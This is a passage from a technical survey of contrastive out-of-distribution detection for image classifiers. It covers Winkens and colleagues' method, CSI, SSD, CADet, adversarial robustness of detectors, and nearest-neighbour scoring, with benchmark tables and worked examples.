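| With label smoothing | 74.1% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| With contrastive training | 72.1% | 90.9% | 98.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% |

The full method gains 14.4 points over the plain network on the near OOD pair. Label smoothing alone provides 10.2 of these points and adds almost no computation, whereas contrastive training adds 1,000 epochs. On top of label smoothing, contrastive training adds 4.2 points on the near OOD pair, 2.1 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on SVHN. These gains are larger than the variation between runs, so contrastive training seems to help, but much less than a comparison with the plain network suggests.

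The gain on SVHN is small partly because there was little room for improvement. It removes roughly a third of the remaining errors in ordering pairs of ID and OOD examples, compared with about a sixth on the near-OOD dataset pair.

The plain network is also a weak baseline. Its AUROC of 63.9% on the near OOD pair is 13 points below the published result for softmax probability, a much simpler score. Its problems are clearer on two more sets of outliers, scene photographs from Places365 and random noise.

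| Training data | Outliers | AUROC, plain network | AUROC, joint training | FPR95, plain network | FPR95, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 82.0% | 95.3% | 69.2% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 99.1% | 100% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 51.8% | 82.0% | 96.4% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 53.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 0.2% |

Random noise is about as far OOD as an image can be, and the plain CIFAR-100 network barely separates it from photographs. This is more likely because the Gaussian score doesn't suit the network's features than because they lack fine distinctions between similar objects. If so, some of the 14.4 points come from making the features easier to fit with a Gaussian, rather than from adding information to them.

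Winkens and colleagues suspect that the score needs the tighter clusters from label smoothing to work well. They don't report softmax probability on the same four networks, which would help separate the two effects. They also don't report how accurately the networks classify ID images, so it's unclear whether the better detectors also classify better.

Their other evidence concerns individual outliers. They rank each outlier by the percentage of ID test images that look more in-distribution than it does, so an outlier ranked 0% looks more in-distribution than every ID test image. (Their definition states the reverse, but their examples only make sense this way.) They measured how much each outlier's rank varied across five training runs. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the average standard deviation fell from 20.7 percentage points with the plain network to 10.6 with the full method.

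They suspect the drop occurs because label-only training finds the useful features only by chance, but the near OOD pair doesn't fit this explanation well. On that pair, the variation was 23.7 points with contrastive training alone, about the same as the plain network's 23.3, and the full method only reduced it to 19.3. Two networks trained in the same way can still differ considerably in which near OOD images they reject.

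### Temperature, width and loss weight

Winkens and colleagues also varied three settings of the full method one at a time.

| Setting | Value | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.01 | 57.8% | 49.5% | 48.1% |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 77.4% | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| Temperature | 1 | 78.7% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Temperature | 2 | 78.6% | 91.9% | 99.0% |
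| Width | 1 | 74.2% | 89.8% | 97.8% |
| Width | 2 | 77.1% | 92.7% | 99.2% |
| Width | 4 | 78.9% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Loss weight $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 72.1% | 88.3% | 99.3% |
| Loss weight $\lambda$ | 10 | 77.9% | 92.7% | 99.4% |
| Loss weight $\lambda$ | 1,000 | 77.9% | 92.9% | 99.3% |

They consider a temperature of 1 the best, whereas SimCLR did best at 0.1 for classification. Detection scores at these two temperatures differ by about one point. At 0.01, detection falls to around chance on both CIFAR-10 pairs. At that temperature, a negative whose similarity is just 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the push, so each view is effectively pushed away only from its closest few negatives. At a temperature of 1, the closest possible negative gets only about seven times the push of the most distant one. A more even push may suit this method because the labels already provide the class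 structure, but the experiments don't test that.

Increasing the weight of the classification loss improves detection up to a weight of about 10 and makes little difference after that, with similar results at 100 and 1,000. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the 1,000 epochs of contrastive training in the first stage, rather than from keeping the contrastive loss in the second. These results don't settle the question, because the classification loss has less influence once the network reaches the smoothed targets. A direct test would be to drop the contrastive loss from the second stage, but Winkens and colleagues don't report one.

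They say that their method needs no OOD data for training or tuning. This is true of the procedure itself, but they don't explain how to choose these settings from ID images alone, and for each setting they report only AUROCs on the benchmark outliers. Fortunately, the choice makes little difference across a wide range of temperatures and loss weights, though width matters more.

### Outliers that resemble the training classes

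Some CIFAR-100 classes are much harder than others for a CIFAR-10 detector to recognize as OOD. Leopards are harder than oranges, for example, because they look somewhat like CIFAR-10's cats and dogs. To measure this difficulty, Winkens and colleagues introduce *confusion log probability* (CLP). They train classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together, with correct labels for both, and check how much probability the classifiers still assign to the ID classes when given an outlier.

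They use five ResNet-34 networks, each trained on all 486 classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise. Let $c_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$ for image $x$, averaged over the five networks. For a set $D$ of test outliers and the set $C_{\text{in}}$ of ID classes,

$$\text{CLP} = \log\left( \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x) \right).$$

A value close to 0 means the classifiers classify nearly all the outliers as ID images, and a very negative value means they almost never do. Relative to CIFAR-10, leopards have a CLP of −1.93, or a probability of about 15%, and oak trees have a CLP of −5.34, or about 0.5%. One can compute CLP for a dataset, a class or a single image, but only with labelled outliers, so it can be used to evaluate a detector but not as part of one.

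CLP doesn't depend on the detectors being compared, unlike the method Zhang and colleagues used for ImageNet, which sorted by detector performance. CLP is less informative for very distant outliers. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the far OOD datasets is only as reliable as the classifiers' estimates of very small probabilities.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, contrastive training raised the AUROC by 18 points on the CIFAR-100 images with a CLP between −5 and 0. The classifiers give these images a probability of at least 0.7% of belonging to the ID classes. For the most similar classes, the network without contrastive training did worse than chance.

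Winkens and colleagues don't state whether the comparison network had label smoothing, which affects how to interpret the 18-point gain. The AUROC over a mixed set of outliers is the average of the AUROCs over its parts, weighted by size. When the network already had label smoothing, contrastive training added only 2.1 points over all CIFAR-100 images. If that was the comparison and no group of outliers got worse, the images with the 18-point gain can make up at most 12% of the total. The full method beat the plain network by 11.8 points, so if that was the comparison, these images could make up as much as two thirds, but part of the gain would then come from label smoothing.

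CLP also doesn't explain why some training sets are harder than others. The classifiers give CIFAR-100 images an average probability of 8.9% of belonging to CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 images only a 1.5% probability of belonging to CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 images are the nearer outliers by this measure, yet they are much easier to detect, with an AUROC of 92.9% compared with 78.3%. A detector trained on CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes to model and a tenth of the images for each, which may matter more than how similar the outliers are.

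### Buses and pickup trucks

Winkens and colleagues show the CIFAR-100 images that networks trained on CIFAR-10 most wrongly accepted. Many of the plain network's worst mistakes make little sense to a person. For example, it matched a forest, a caterpillar and a lobster to the class "frog", with ranks of 0% or 1%. Contrastive training raised their ranks to between 77% and 86%, and eight of the twelve images shown rose above 50%.

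Ten of the twelve worst mistakes after contrastive training are vehicles: seven pickup trucks, two buses and a streetcar. The network matched all of them to "automobile" or "truck". The plain network had done better on most of these images, and one pickup truck fell from a rank of 49% to 8%. Both lists exaggerate the difference between the networks, because another network will usually do better on images chosen as one network's worst mistakes. Still, the kind of mistake changed. Accepting a pickup truck as a truck is more understandable than accepting a forest as a frog, although both count the same in the benchmark.

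Contrastive training teaches the network to distinguish individual cars and trucks, but not to separate trucks from pickup trucks as classes. The classification loss then pulls similar vehicles towards the known classes. Winkens and colleagues note that such pairs of classes are also among the hardest for classifiers trained with labels for both, so a detector trained without pickup trucks can hardly be expected to do well on them.

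### Differences in network size

Most of the competing results came from smaller networks. The published SVHN figures for softmax probability and the earlier Mahalanobis detector match those that Lee and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-34. Hendrycks and colleagues used 40-layer networks for outlier exposure. Winkens and colleagues used a ResNet-50 at three times the normal width, which gives most layers about nine times as many weights because their inputs and outputs both triple.

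The claim that joint training beats earlier methods depends on using a wide network. At normal width, joint training reaches 74.2% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, below the 77.1% for softmax probability on a smaller network. On SVHN it reaches 97.8%, below the earlier Mahalanobis detector's 99.1%. Width doesn't affect the comparison between the four versions of the wide network, since they are all the same size.

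Winkens and colleagues reply that contrastive training needs extra capacity to store more features, and that the Mahalanobis approach doesn't benefit from extra capacity. Their experiments vary the width only for the full method, so they don't establish the second point. Their plain wide network did worse than the earlier Mahalanobis detector on all three pairs, but that detector also used several layers, a shared covariance matrix and OOD images for tuning, so the difference could have other causes.

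### Too few images for the covariance matrix

The score requires the inverse of each class's covariance matrix, which doesn't exist for CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10 because each class has too few training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class. The differences between 500 points and their mean span at most 499 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 5,645 of the 6,144 directions. The determinant is then zero, so its logarithm is undefined, and computing the distance involves division by zero. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, which still leaves at least 1,145 directions with no variance.

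*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem and two remedies. The first is to use a single covariance matrix for all classes, which here would be estimated from 50,000 images. The second is to reduce the number of dimensions beforehand with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the features vary most. In the paper's experiments, this kept 99.5% of the variance while sometimes removing up to 90% of the dimensions.

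Winkens and colleagues mention neither remedy. They write that they fit a separate covariance matrix for each class with the standard estimators, and don't mention *regularisation*, a correction that makes the matrix invertible. They must have done something to obtain their scores, perhaps adding a small constant to every variance or computing the covariance from many altered copies of each image. Thirteen copies would give 6,500 vectors per CIFAR-100 class, slightly more than the number of dimensions.

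The choice could change which images the detector rejects. Suppose the training images of a class vary in $x_1$ but all have $x_2 = 0$, and a test image has a typical $x_1$ but an $x_2$ of 4. Adding 0.01 to each variance makes the squared distance $4^2/0.01 = 1{,}600$, so the detector will almost certainly reject the image. Ignoring directions without variance, as a pseudo-inverse does, makes the distance 0, so the image looks typical. With CIFAR-100, more than nine tenths of the directions have no variance within a class, like $x_2$.

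All four versions of the wide network presumably used the same correction, so the comparison between them can still be fair. But the correction might favour some features over others, and could be one reason the plain CIFAR-100 network failed on random noise. Anyone trying to reproduce the 78.3% would have to guess which correction to use.

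## Contrastive detection without class labels

Winkens and colleagues' method needs a class label for every training image. Many image collections have no labels, and adding them can be expensive, especially when the classes are fine-grained. A detector for such a collection has to learn from unlabelled ID images alone. Without labels, it has no class logits from which to compute the maximum softmax probability, and it can't fit one Gaussian per class.

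Researchers test such detectors in two settings. In the multi-class setting, they train on a dataset such as CIFAR-10 without its labels and use other datasets as outliers. In the one-class setting, they train on a single class, such as the cars in CIFAR-10, and treat the other nine classes as outliers. They repeat this for every class and average the ten AUROCs. The one-class setting does use labels in a sense, because researchers need them to select the training images.

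### Predicting rotation

An early solution was to train the network on a task that supplies its own labels. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated each training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the angle. This requires some knowledge of shape, because a zebra's stripes may be enough to identify the animal but not to tell whether it is upside down. To score a new image, the detector rotates it in the same four ways and measures how well the network predicts the angles, on the assumption that the network does worse with unfamiliar objects.

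A version of rotation prediction that also predicted shifts in position reached a mean AUROC of 90.1% on one-class CIFAR-10. But a network can often predict the rotation angle without learning much about the object, for example from a strip of sky. When the training data were 30 varied ImageNet classes and the outliers were photographs of places, rotation prediction scored 52.6%, barely above chance. Photographs of places also show sky and ground, which may be why the network could easily predict their rotation too.

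### Rotated copies as negatives

*CSI* ("contrasting shifted instances"; Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) combines rotation with SimCLR. SimCLR leaves rotation out of its random alterations because matching an upside-down car to an upright one can make the features worse for classification. CSI instead trains the network to tell the two apart.

1. Turn every image in the batch by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and treat the results as four different images.
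2. Make two views of each with SimCLR's usual alterations, and compute the SimCLR loss over all of them.
3. Add a linear layer to the encoder that predicts the angle, and compute its classification loss.
4. Train on the sum of the two losses.

Tack and colleagues rotated 128 original images to make batches of 512, then used two views of each image, for a total of 1,024. Each view has 1,022 negatives, six of which show the same picture at a different rotation. The rotated copies act as artificial outliers that resemble the training images but differ from them.

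The table compares six alterations on one-class CIFAR-10, where plain SimCLR reaches an AUROC of 87.9%. The first column of figures gives plain SimCLR's AUROC when the altered training images serve as outliers. The other two give the AUROC on real outliers when training treats the altered copies as positives or as negatives.

| Alteration | Altered copies as outliers | Used as positives | Used as negatives |
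|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled pieces | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Blanked-out patch | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Added noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

Every alteration improved detection when used as a negative, and all but blur worsened it when used as a positive. For rotation, the difference between the two uses was almost 18 points. Tack and colleagues recommend choosing the alteration with the highest value in the first column, which one can compute without real outliers. The two alterations with the highest values are also the two that help most here, but the rule isn't precise, since a blanked-out patch ranks above blur and noise but helps less than either.

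The gain is specific to detection. On unlabelled CIFAR-10, a linear classifier was 90.5% accurate with SimCLR's features and 90.2% with CSI's.

### How CSI scores an image

The basic score multiplies two quantities. One is the cosine similarity between the new image and the most similar training image, and the other is the length of the new image's vector:

$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \, \mathrm{sim}\big(u(x_m), u(x)\big) \cdot \lVert u(x) \rVert.$$

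Here $u$ is the output of the projection head and $x_m$ runs over the training images. If two images both have a similarity of 0.9 to their nearest training image, but their vectors have lengths 20 and 12, they score 18 and 10.8. Tack and colleagues use the head's output rather than the encoder's features.

The full score also uses the rotations. For each angle $r$, the detector turns the new image by $r$ and computes two numbers. The first, $s_{\text{con}}^{(r)}$, is the basic score against training images turned by the same angle. The second, $\ell_r$, is the logit that the rotation layer gives to the correct angle. The final score adds them up:

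$$s_{\text{CSI}}(x) = \sum_{r} \left[ \frac{s_{\text{con}}^{(r)}(x)}{\bar{n}_r} + \frac{\ell_r(x)}{\bar{\ell}_r} \right].$$

The divisors $\bar{n}_r$ and $\bar{\ell}_r$ are the average vector length and the average correct logit over the training images at that angle. They put all eight terms on the same scale, so training images score 8 on average.

Tack and colleagues also average the score over cropped and otherwise altered copies of the new image. Going from 4 copies to 40 raised the AUROC from 92.2% to 94.1% on one-class CIFAR-10, but took ten times the computation. The search for the nearest training image can be shortened with less loss, since replacing the training set with 1% as many cluster centres lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points.

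### Results and ablation

CSI raised the best one-class results from 90.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10, from 79.8% to 89.6% on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and from 85.7% to 91.6% on the 30 ImageNet classes. Trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, it reached 89.2% with CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, compared with 85.8% for an ordinary classifier of the same size trained with labels and scored by softmax probability.

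The one-class averages obscure poor results on some pairs of classes. A CSI detector trained on cats scores 67.0% when the outliers are dogs, and one trained on deer scores 69.0% against horses. Swapping the training and outlier classes can also change the score considerably. A detector trained on trucks scores 72.3% against cars, whereas one trained on cars scores 95.0% against trucks.

Both new losses contribute to the result on one-class CIFAR-10, with each network scored by the matching parts of the full score:

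| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 87.9% |
| Rotation prediction only | 88.6% |
| SimCLR with rotated copies as negatives | 91.6% |
| Both, the full CSI loss | 94.3% |

Some of the 6.4-point gain over SimCLR comes from the score rather than the features. On the fully trained network, the basic score $s_{\text{con}}$ reached 91.3% without rotations or averaging, so more than half of the gain comes from the features. The rotation logits alone reached 93.8% on that network, 5 points more than on a network trained only to predict rotation, so contrastive training seems to make the rotation layer a better detector too.

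### Which images have a right way up

Rotated images work as artificial outliers only if they look different from the training images. Photographs of cars nearly always have the wheels at the bottom, so an upside-down car is outside the training distribution. The network has to learn how the parts of a car are arranged to distinguish it from an upright one. CSI's AUROC is 99.1% for cars and 98.7% for horses, compared with 89.9% for airplanes, which people photograph from many angles.

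Orientation can't be the whole explanation, though. SSD, a contrastive detector described below, scores 98.5% on cars, so cars are easy even without rotation. CSI's lead over SSD is larger for airplanes (7 points) and for birds and deer (9 points each) than for cars. The two methods also differ in other ways, and Tack and colleagues don't give results by class for plain SimCLR, which would show where rotation itself helps.

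CSI with rotation works poorly on images that have no natural upright position. A photograph of woven cloth turned by 90 degrees is still an ordinary photograph of cloth, so the contrastive loss pushes apart images that are equally in-distribution, and the rotation layer has nothing to learn. When Tack and colleagues trained on photographs of textures and used textiles as outliers, CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, but replacing rotation with added noise made it better than SimCLR. They point out that steel surfaces and aerial photographs also lack a natural upright position, as do many microscope images.

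The right alteration therefore depends on the data. *CSI*'s selection rule can help choose one using only training images, but only if at least one of the candidates works. Despite this limitation, *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) treats CSI as a particularly strong baseline for finding new classes.

### Why vector length carries information

When Tack and colleagues tested the two factors in their score separately, length alone did better than similarity alone on all three datasets. This is surprising because the loss does not depend on length.

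| One-class dataset | Similarity only | Length only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 83.2% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

Tack and colleagues suspected that lengthening the vectors for two views of an image is an easy way for the network to make them point in the same direction. Suppose the vectors are $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$, which have a cosine similarity of $(16-9)/25 = 0.28$. If the first coordinate of each grows to 12 and the second stays the same, the similarity rises to $(144-9)/153 = 0.88$. The vectors are still 6 apart, but that gap is now smaller relative to their length.

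Le-Gia and Ahn (2024), in *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made this precise. They model the vectors of an image's altered copies as draws from a normal distribution whose mean has length $\mu$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along the direction of the mean. They prove that the expected cosine similarity of two copies $X$ and $Y$ increases with $\mu$, and that

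$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}(X, Y)\right] \le \big(\Phi(\mu/\sigma) - \Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\big)^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\mu = \sigma$, the expected similarity can't exceed 0.47, however little the copies vary in other directions. At $\mu = 2\sigma$ the limit is 0.91. A network can't align the views of an image well unless their mean is long compared with their spread.

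Training applies this pressure only to training images. New images of the same kind presumably benefit because the network treats them similarly, while outliers benefit less. In an experiment with CIFAR-10's cats, the vector lengths for both cats and outliers rose quickly in the first few epochs and then gradually fell, but those for cats ended up larger. So training doesn't keep lengthening ID vectors, although Tack and colleagues' explanation might suggest that it does. The spread of the altered copies was about the same for cats and CIFAR-100 outliers, which differed mainly in the ratio of length to spread.

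The theorem shows that length helps alignment, but it doesn't prove that outliers must have short vectors. An unfamiliar image could have a long vector if it contains strong versions of the features the network has learned.

Le-Gia and Ahn also use vector length during training. They add a loss that shrinks the vectors of known outliers towards zero, which separates the two groups further. This offers a way to handle aerial and microscope images without rotation, but it needs a set of outlier images. They found that using outliers too different from the ID data can make detection worse.

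### SSD

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) use a much simpler method than CSI in *SSD*. They train a ResNet-50 with the plain SimCLR loss and scale the encoder's features to length 1, which discards the feature length that CSI relies on. They then fit a single Gaussian to the features of the whole training set and score a new image by its negative squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, so a high score means in-distribution.

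Ordinary distance works less well because it depends mostly on the directions in which the features vary most, and Sehwag and colleagues found those directions least useful for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. They also tried fitting a separate Gaussian to each cluster of training images, but a single Gaussian worked best for features from the network's last block. Estimating a single covariance matrix from all 50,000 images, with 2,048 feature dimensions, also avoids the shortage of images per class in Winkens and colleagues' method.

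SSD reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly above CSI's 89.2%, but it used a larger network. In the one-class setting it did worse than CSI, averaging 90.0% on CIFAR-10 compared with 94.3%. Sehwag and colleagues reached that average only after changing the training to push images apart less, by lowering the temperature and adding a small penalty for features far from the batch average. This fits Sohn and colleagues' argument that spreading out the images of a single class can hurt detection.

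How much detection performance SSD loses without labels depends on the comparison. All figures below come from Sehwag and colleagues. "Gaussian score" means the Mahalanobis distance.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, no labels | 90.6% | 99.6% | 69.6% | 94.9% |
| Ordinary classifier, Gaussian score | 90.6% | 99.6% | 55.3% | 94.5% |
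| Ordinary classifier, softmax probability | 89.8% | 95.9% | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| SSD with labels in the contrastive loss | 93.4% | 99.9% | 78.3% | 98.2% |

SSD does no worse than the second row, and it is ahead on 15 of the 23 dataset pairs that Sehwag and colleagues tested in this way, with three ties. But the Gaussian score works poorly with an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, SSD is 8.4 points behind plain softmax probability and 8.7 points behind its own version with labels. Adding labels to the loss but keeping the Gaussian score raised the AUROC by only 2.5 points, to 72.1%. The rest of the 8.7-point gap came from training a small classifier on the features and using its softmax probability as the score. For this pair, labels seem to matter more for scoring the features than for learning them.

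SSD also failed on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be difficult for detectors trained on ImageNet. It reached 45.2%, worse than chance, whereas a network trained with labels reached 75.5% using the same detection score.

Extra data can make up for some of this. Sehwag and colleagues tested this on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images and a large unlabelled set. Adding 10,000 of the unlabelled images raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%. A few known outliers can also help. Using five images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes raised the CIFAR-100 detector's AUROC from 69.6% to 78.3%, as much as it gained from 50,000 labels. However, those 50 images came from the same dataset as the test outliers, and outliers are rarely known that well in advance.

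### Comparing an image with its own copies

CSI and SSD both compare a new image with the training data. *CADet* (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) also compares it with altered copies of itself. It is meant to be a single detector for both new classes and *adversarially perturbed* images, which someone has changed slightly to make a network make a mistake. Such an image may show a familiar class and look normal to a person.

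CADet uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR. It makes 50 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the test image and computes two averages. The first, $m_{\text{in}}$, is the average similarity between those copies. The second, $m_{\text{out}}$, is their average similarity to altered copies of 300 held-out ID images. The score is

$$s_{\text{CADet}}(x) = m_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma\, m_{\text{out}}(x),$$

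where $\gamma$ makes the two terms vary equally over another 2,000 ID images. Training taught the network to match copies of ordinary images, so it should match copies of unusual ones less well.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues' averages show why they need both terms. iNaturalist here is a set of plant photographs from species outside ImageNet.

| Test images | Average $m_{\text{in}}$ | Average $m_{\text{out}}$ |
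|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 0.972 | 0.321 |
| iNaturalist | 0.967 | 0.296 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.969 | 0.275 |
| Perturbed ImageNet, three kinds | 0.948 to 0.954 | 0.302 to 0.311 |

The differences in $m_{\text{in}}$ are small, but so is its standard deviation over ID images, which is about 0.009. Perturbed images are two or more standard deviations below the ID average, while new classes are at most about half a standard deviation below it. For $m_{\text{out}}$, whose standard deviation is about 0.041, new classes are further from the ID average than perturbed images are.

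On perturbed images, CADet's average AUROC was 96.1%, compared with 73.5% for the best alternative that didn't need examples of perturbed images. When Guille-Escuret and colleagues applied CADet to a network trained with labels, its AUROC fell to 76.6%, so its performance here depends heavily on contrastive training.

CADet is less impressive on new classes. It reached 82.3% on ImageNet-O, compared with 56.1% for softmax probability, but 83.4% on iNaturalist, where softmax probability reached 88.6%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that the contrastive network relies too much on backgrounds, which iNaturalist and ImageNet share. They consider the results with a ResNet-50 too weak for real use. Using 50 copies per image also makes the detector slow, though they found that fewer copies may work nearly as well.

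They also argue that CSI's score is unsuitable for perturbed images. Perturbations typically make an image's vector longer, and CSI scores images with longer vectors as more likely to be in-distribution.

### When the perturbation targets the detector

CADet's 96.1% comes from images perturbed to fool a separate classifier. An adversary who knows about the detector could try to fool the detector instead. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested standard detectors, and several designed to resist perturbation, against small image changes aimed at the detection score itself. On CIFAR-10, almost all of the detectors did worse than chance.

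Perturbations can push AUROC below 50% by lowering the scores of ID images and raising those of OOD images until the order reverses. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 3.3% for CSI on perturbed one-class CIFAR-10, compared with the 94.3% that Tack and colleagues measured on unperturbed images. At 3.3%, nearly every pair of ID and OOD images is in the wrong order. Other detectors did just as badly, including several that score images by distance in the feature space of a pretrained network, so the problem isn't limited to contrastive training.

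The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on perturbed images so that it learns to handle them. Hendrycks and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got every perturbed image wrong. Adversarial training raised accuracy on these images to 44.8%, and adding rotation prediction raised it to 50.4%. However, accuracy on normal images fell from 94.8% to 83.5%.

Detection has proved harder. In the 2025 comparison, the best adversarially trained detector reached 29.6% on one-class CIFAR-10, better than 3.3% but still far below chance. On handwritten digits it reached 77.3%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues think such failures occur partly because adversarial training normally uses only ID images, so the network never learns what a perturbed outlier looks like. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) had already added perturbed outliers to training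 and reported a substantial improvement. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested that method with stronger perturbations, its scores for both ID images and outliers shifted drastically.

Their own detector trains on perturbed ID images, perturbed real outliers and artificial outliers from a generator network. They report that it clearly beats earlier methods on perturbed images and still does well on unperturbed ones. However, it loses the main advantage of CSI and SSD, which need only ID images. Even when outliers are available, making the detector robust to perturbations of one group can make it more vulnerable to perturbations of the other. In a two-dimensional example, training on perturbed ID points widened the region that the detector accepts, while training on perturbed outliers tightened it.

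Some recent results are more encouraging. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence for detectors that, like CSI, compare an image with its nearest normal examples, but use features from large pretrained models. Without the defence, perturbation lowered AUROC from above 75% to between 21% and 34% on three sets of industrial images. With four normal examples for comparison, the defence raised it to 76.2% on one set and to 61.8% and 59.4% on the others, while lowering AUROC on unperturbed images by at most 3.1 points.

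## Contrastive detection with class labels

Winkens and colleagues used class labels in a separate classification loss, alongside a contrastive loss that did not use them. In the labelled version of SSD, Sehwag and colleagues used labels in the contrastive loss itself to determine which images the network should match. Most later contrastive detectors for labelled data build on the same loss.

### Which pairs become positives

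*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) introduced this loss to improve classification. The loss treats all images of one class as positives for each other. For example, a batch of two cats, A and B, and two dogs, C and D, has eight views if each image has two. The table shows how the two losses treat the first view of cat A.

| Loss | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
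| SimCLR | Second view of A | Both views of B, C and D |
| Supervised contrastive | Second view of A, both views of B | Both views of C and D |

The eight views form 28 pairs. SimCLR counts 4 of them as positive and 24 as negative, while the supervised loss counts 12 as positive and 16 as negative. With $P(i)$ for the set of positives of view $i$, the supervised contrastive loss for that view is

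$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, u_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, u_k)/\tau)}.$$

The supervised contrastive loss is SimCLR's loss averaged over the positives. The positives share the softmax probability, so with three of them the loss is lowest when each gets one third, and it can't fall below $\log 3$, about 1.10.

Suppose the first view of A has a similarity of 0.9 to A's second view, 0.6 to both views of B and 0 to the dogs. At a temperature of 0.5, the three positives have probabilities of 0.36, 0.20 and 0.20. Training pulls in a positive with probability $p$ with a strength of $(1/3 - p)/\tau$, which is 0.27 for each view of B. A's second view has a probability above 1/3, so training pushes it away slightly, with a strength of 0.06. Training thus evens out the similarities within a class, until two views of one cat are no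 closer than views of two different cats.

Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In this example, that version would pull hardest on A's second view, with a strength of 0.23 compared with 0.13 for each view of B. It reached 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while the version above reached 78.7%.

The labels only affect the loss for images that share a class with another image in the batch. For the rest, the supervised loss is the same as SimCLR's. In a random batch of 1,024 images from ten equally common classes, each image has about 102 others from its class on average. With 1,000 equally common classes, the average is about one, and more than a third of the images have none.

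### Tighter classes, less detail

Tight classes help because the threshold must accept nearly all ID images. If each class occupies a smaller region, the detector can use a stricter threshold and reject more of the space between classes.

Contrastive training with class labels loses detail within each class. To tell photographs of cats apart without labels, a network might need to learn coat patterns. The supervised loss doesn't encourage this, and it discourages any feature that separates tabby cats from Siamese cats. If the detector later receives a picture of a lynx, coat features might have helped identify it as out-of-distribution. As with SimCLR, the projection head may preserve some of this detail in the encoder's features.

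The direct evidence is mixed. Khosla and colleagues fine-tuned networks on twelve other image datasets, and the average result was 84.3% after supervised contrastive training, 84.8% after SimCLR and 84.7% after ordinary training with labels. The supervised contrastive network did much worse than SimCLR on a dataset of scenes (58.0% compared with 63.5%) but better on breeds of pets (93.5% compared with 89.2%). Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so it can restore details that would remain missing for a detector that uses the original features.

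### The nearest-neighbour score

The Gaussian scores that Winkens and Sehwag used assume that the features form an ellipsoidal cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the features of each class were not normally distributed. With thousands of images, a statistical test can pick up even harmless deviations, so the stronger argument for their nearest-neighbor method is how well it detects outliers.

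1. Scale the encoder's features for every training image to length 1 and store them.
2. Scale the new image's features in the same way.
3. Measure the distance from the new vector to each stored vector.
4. Find the $k$-th smallest distance, $r_k(x)$, and use $s(x) = -r_k(x)$ as the score.

The threshold again comes from ID images alone. Suppose the features have two dimensions, so each scaled vector is a point on a circle. One class has training images at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and another has them at 90, 100 and 110 degrees. With $k = 2$, a new image at 12 degrees is 8 degrees from its second-nearest neighbour, a distance of 0.14. An outlier at 55 degrees is 35 degrees from its second-nearest neighbour, a distance of 0.60. The score is the negative of this distance, so a threshold of $-0.3$ accepts the new image and rejects the outlier.

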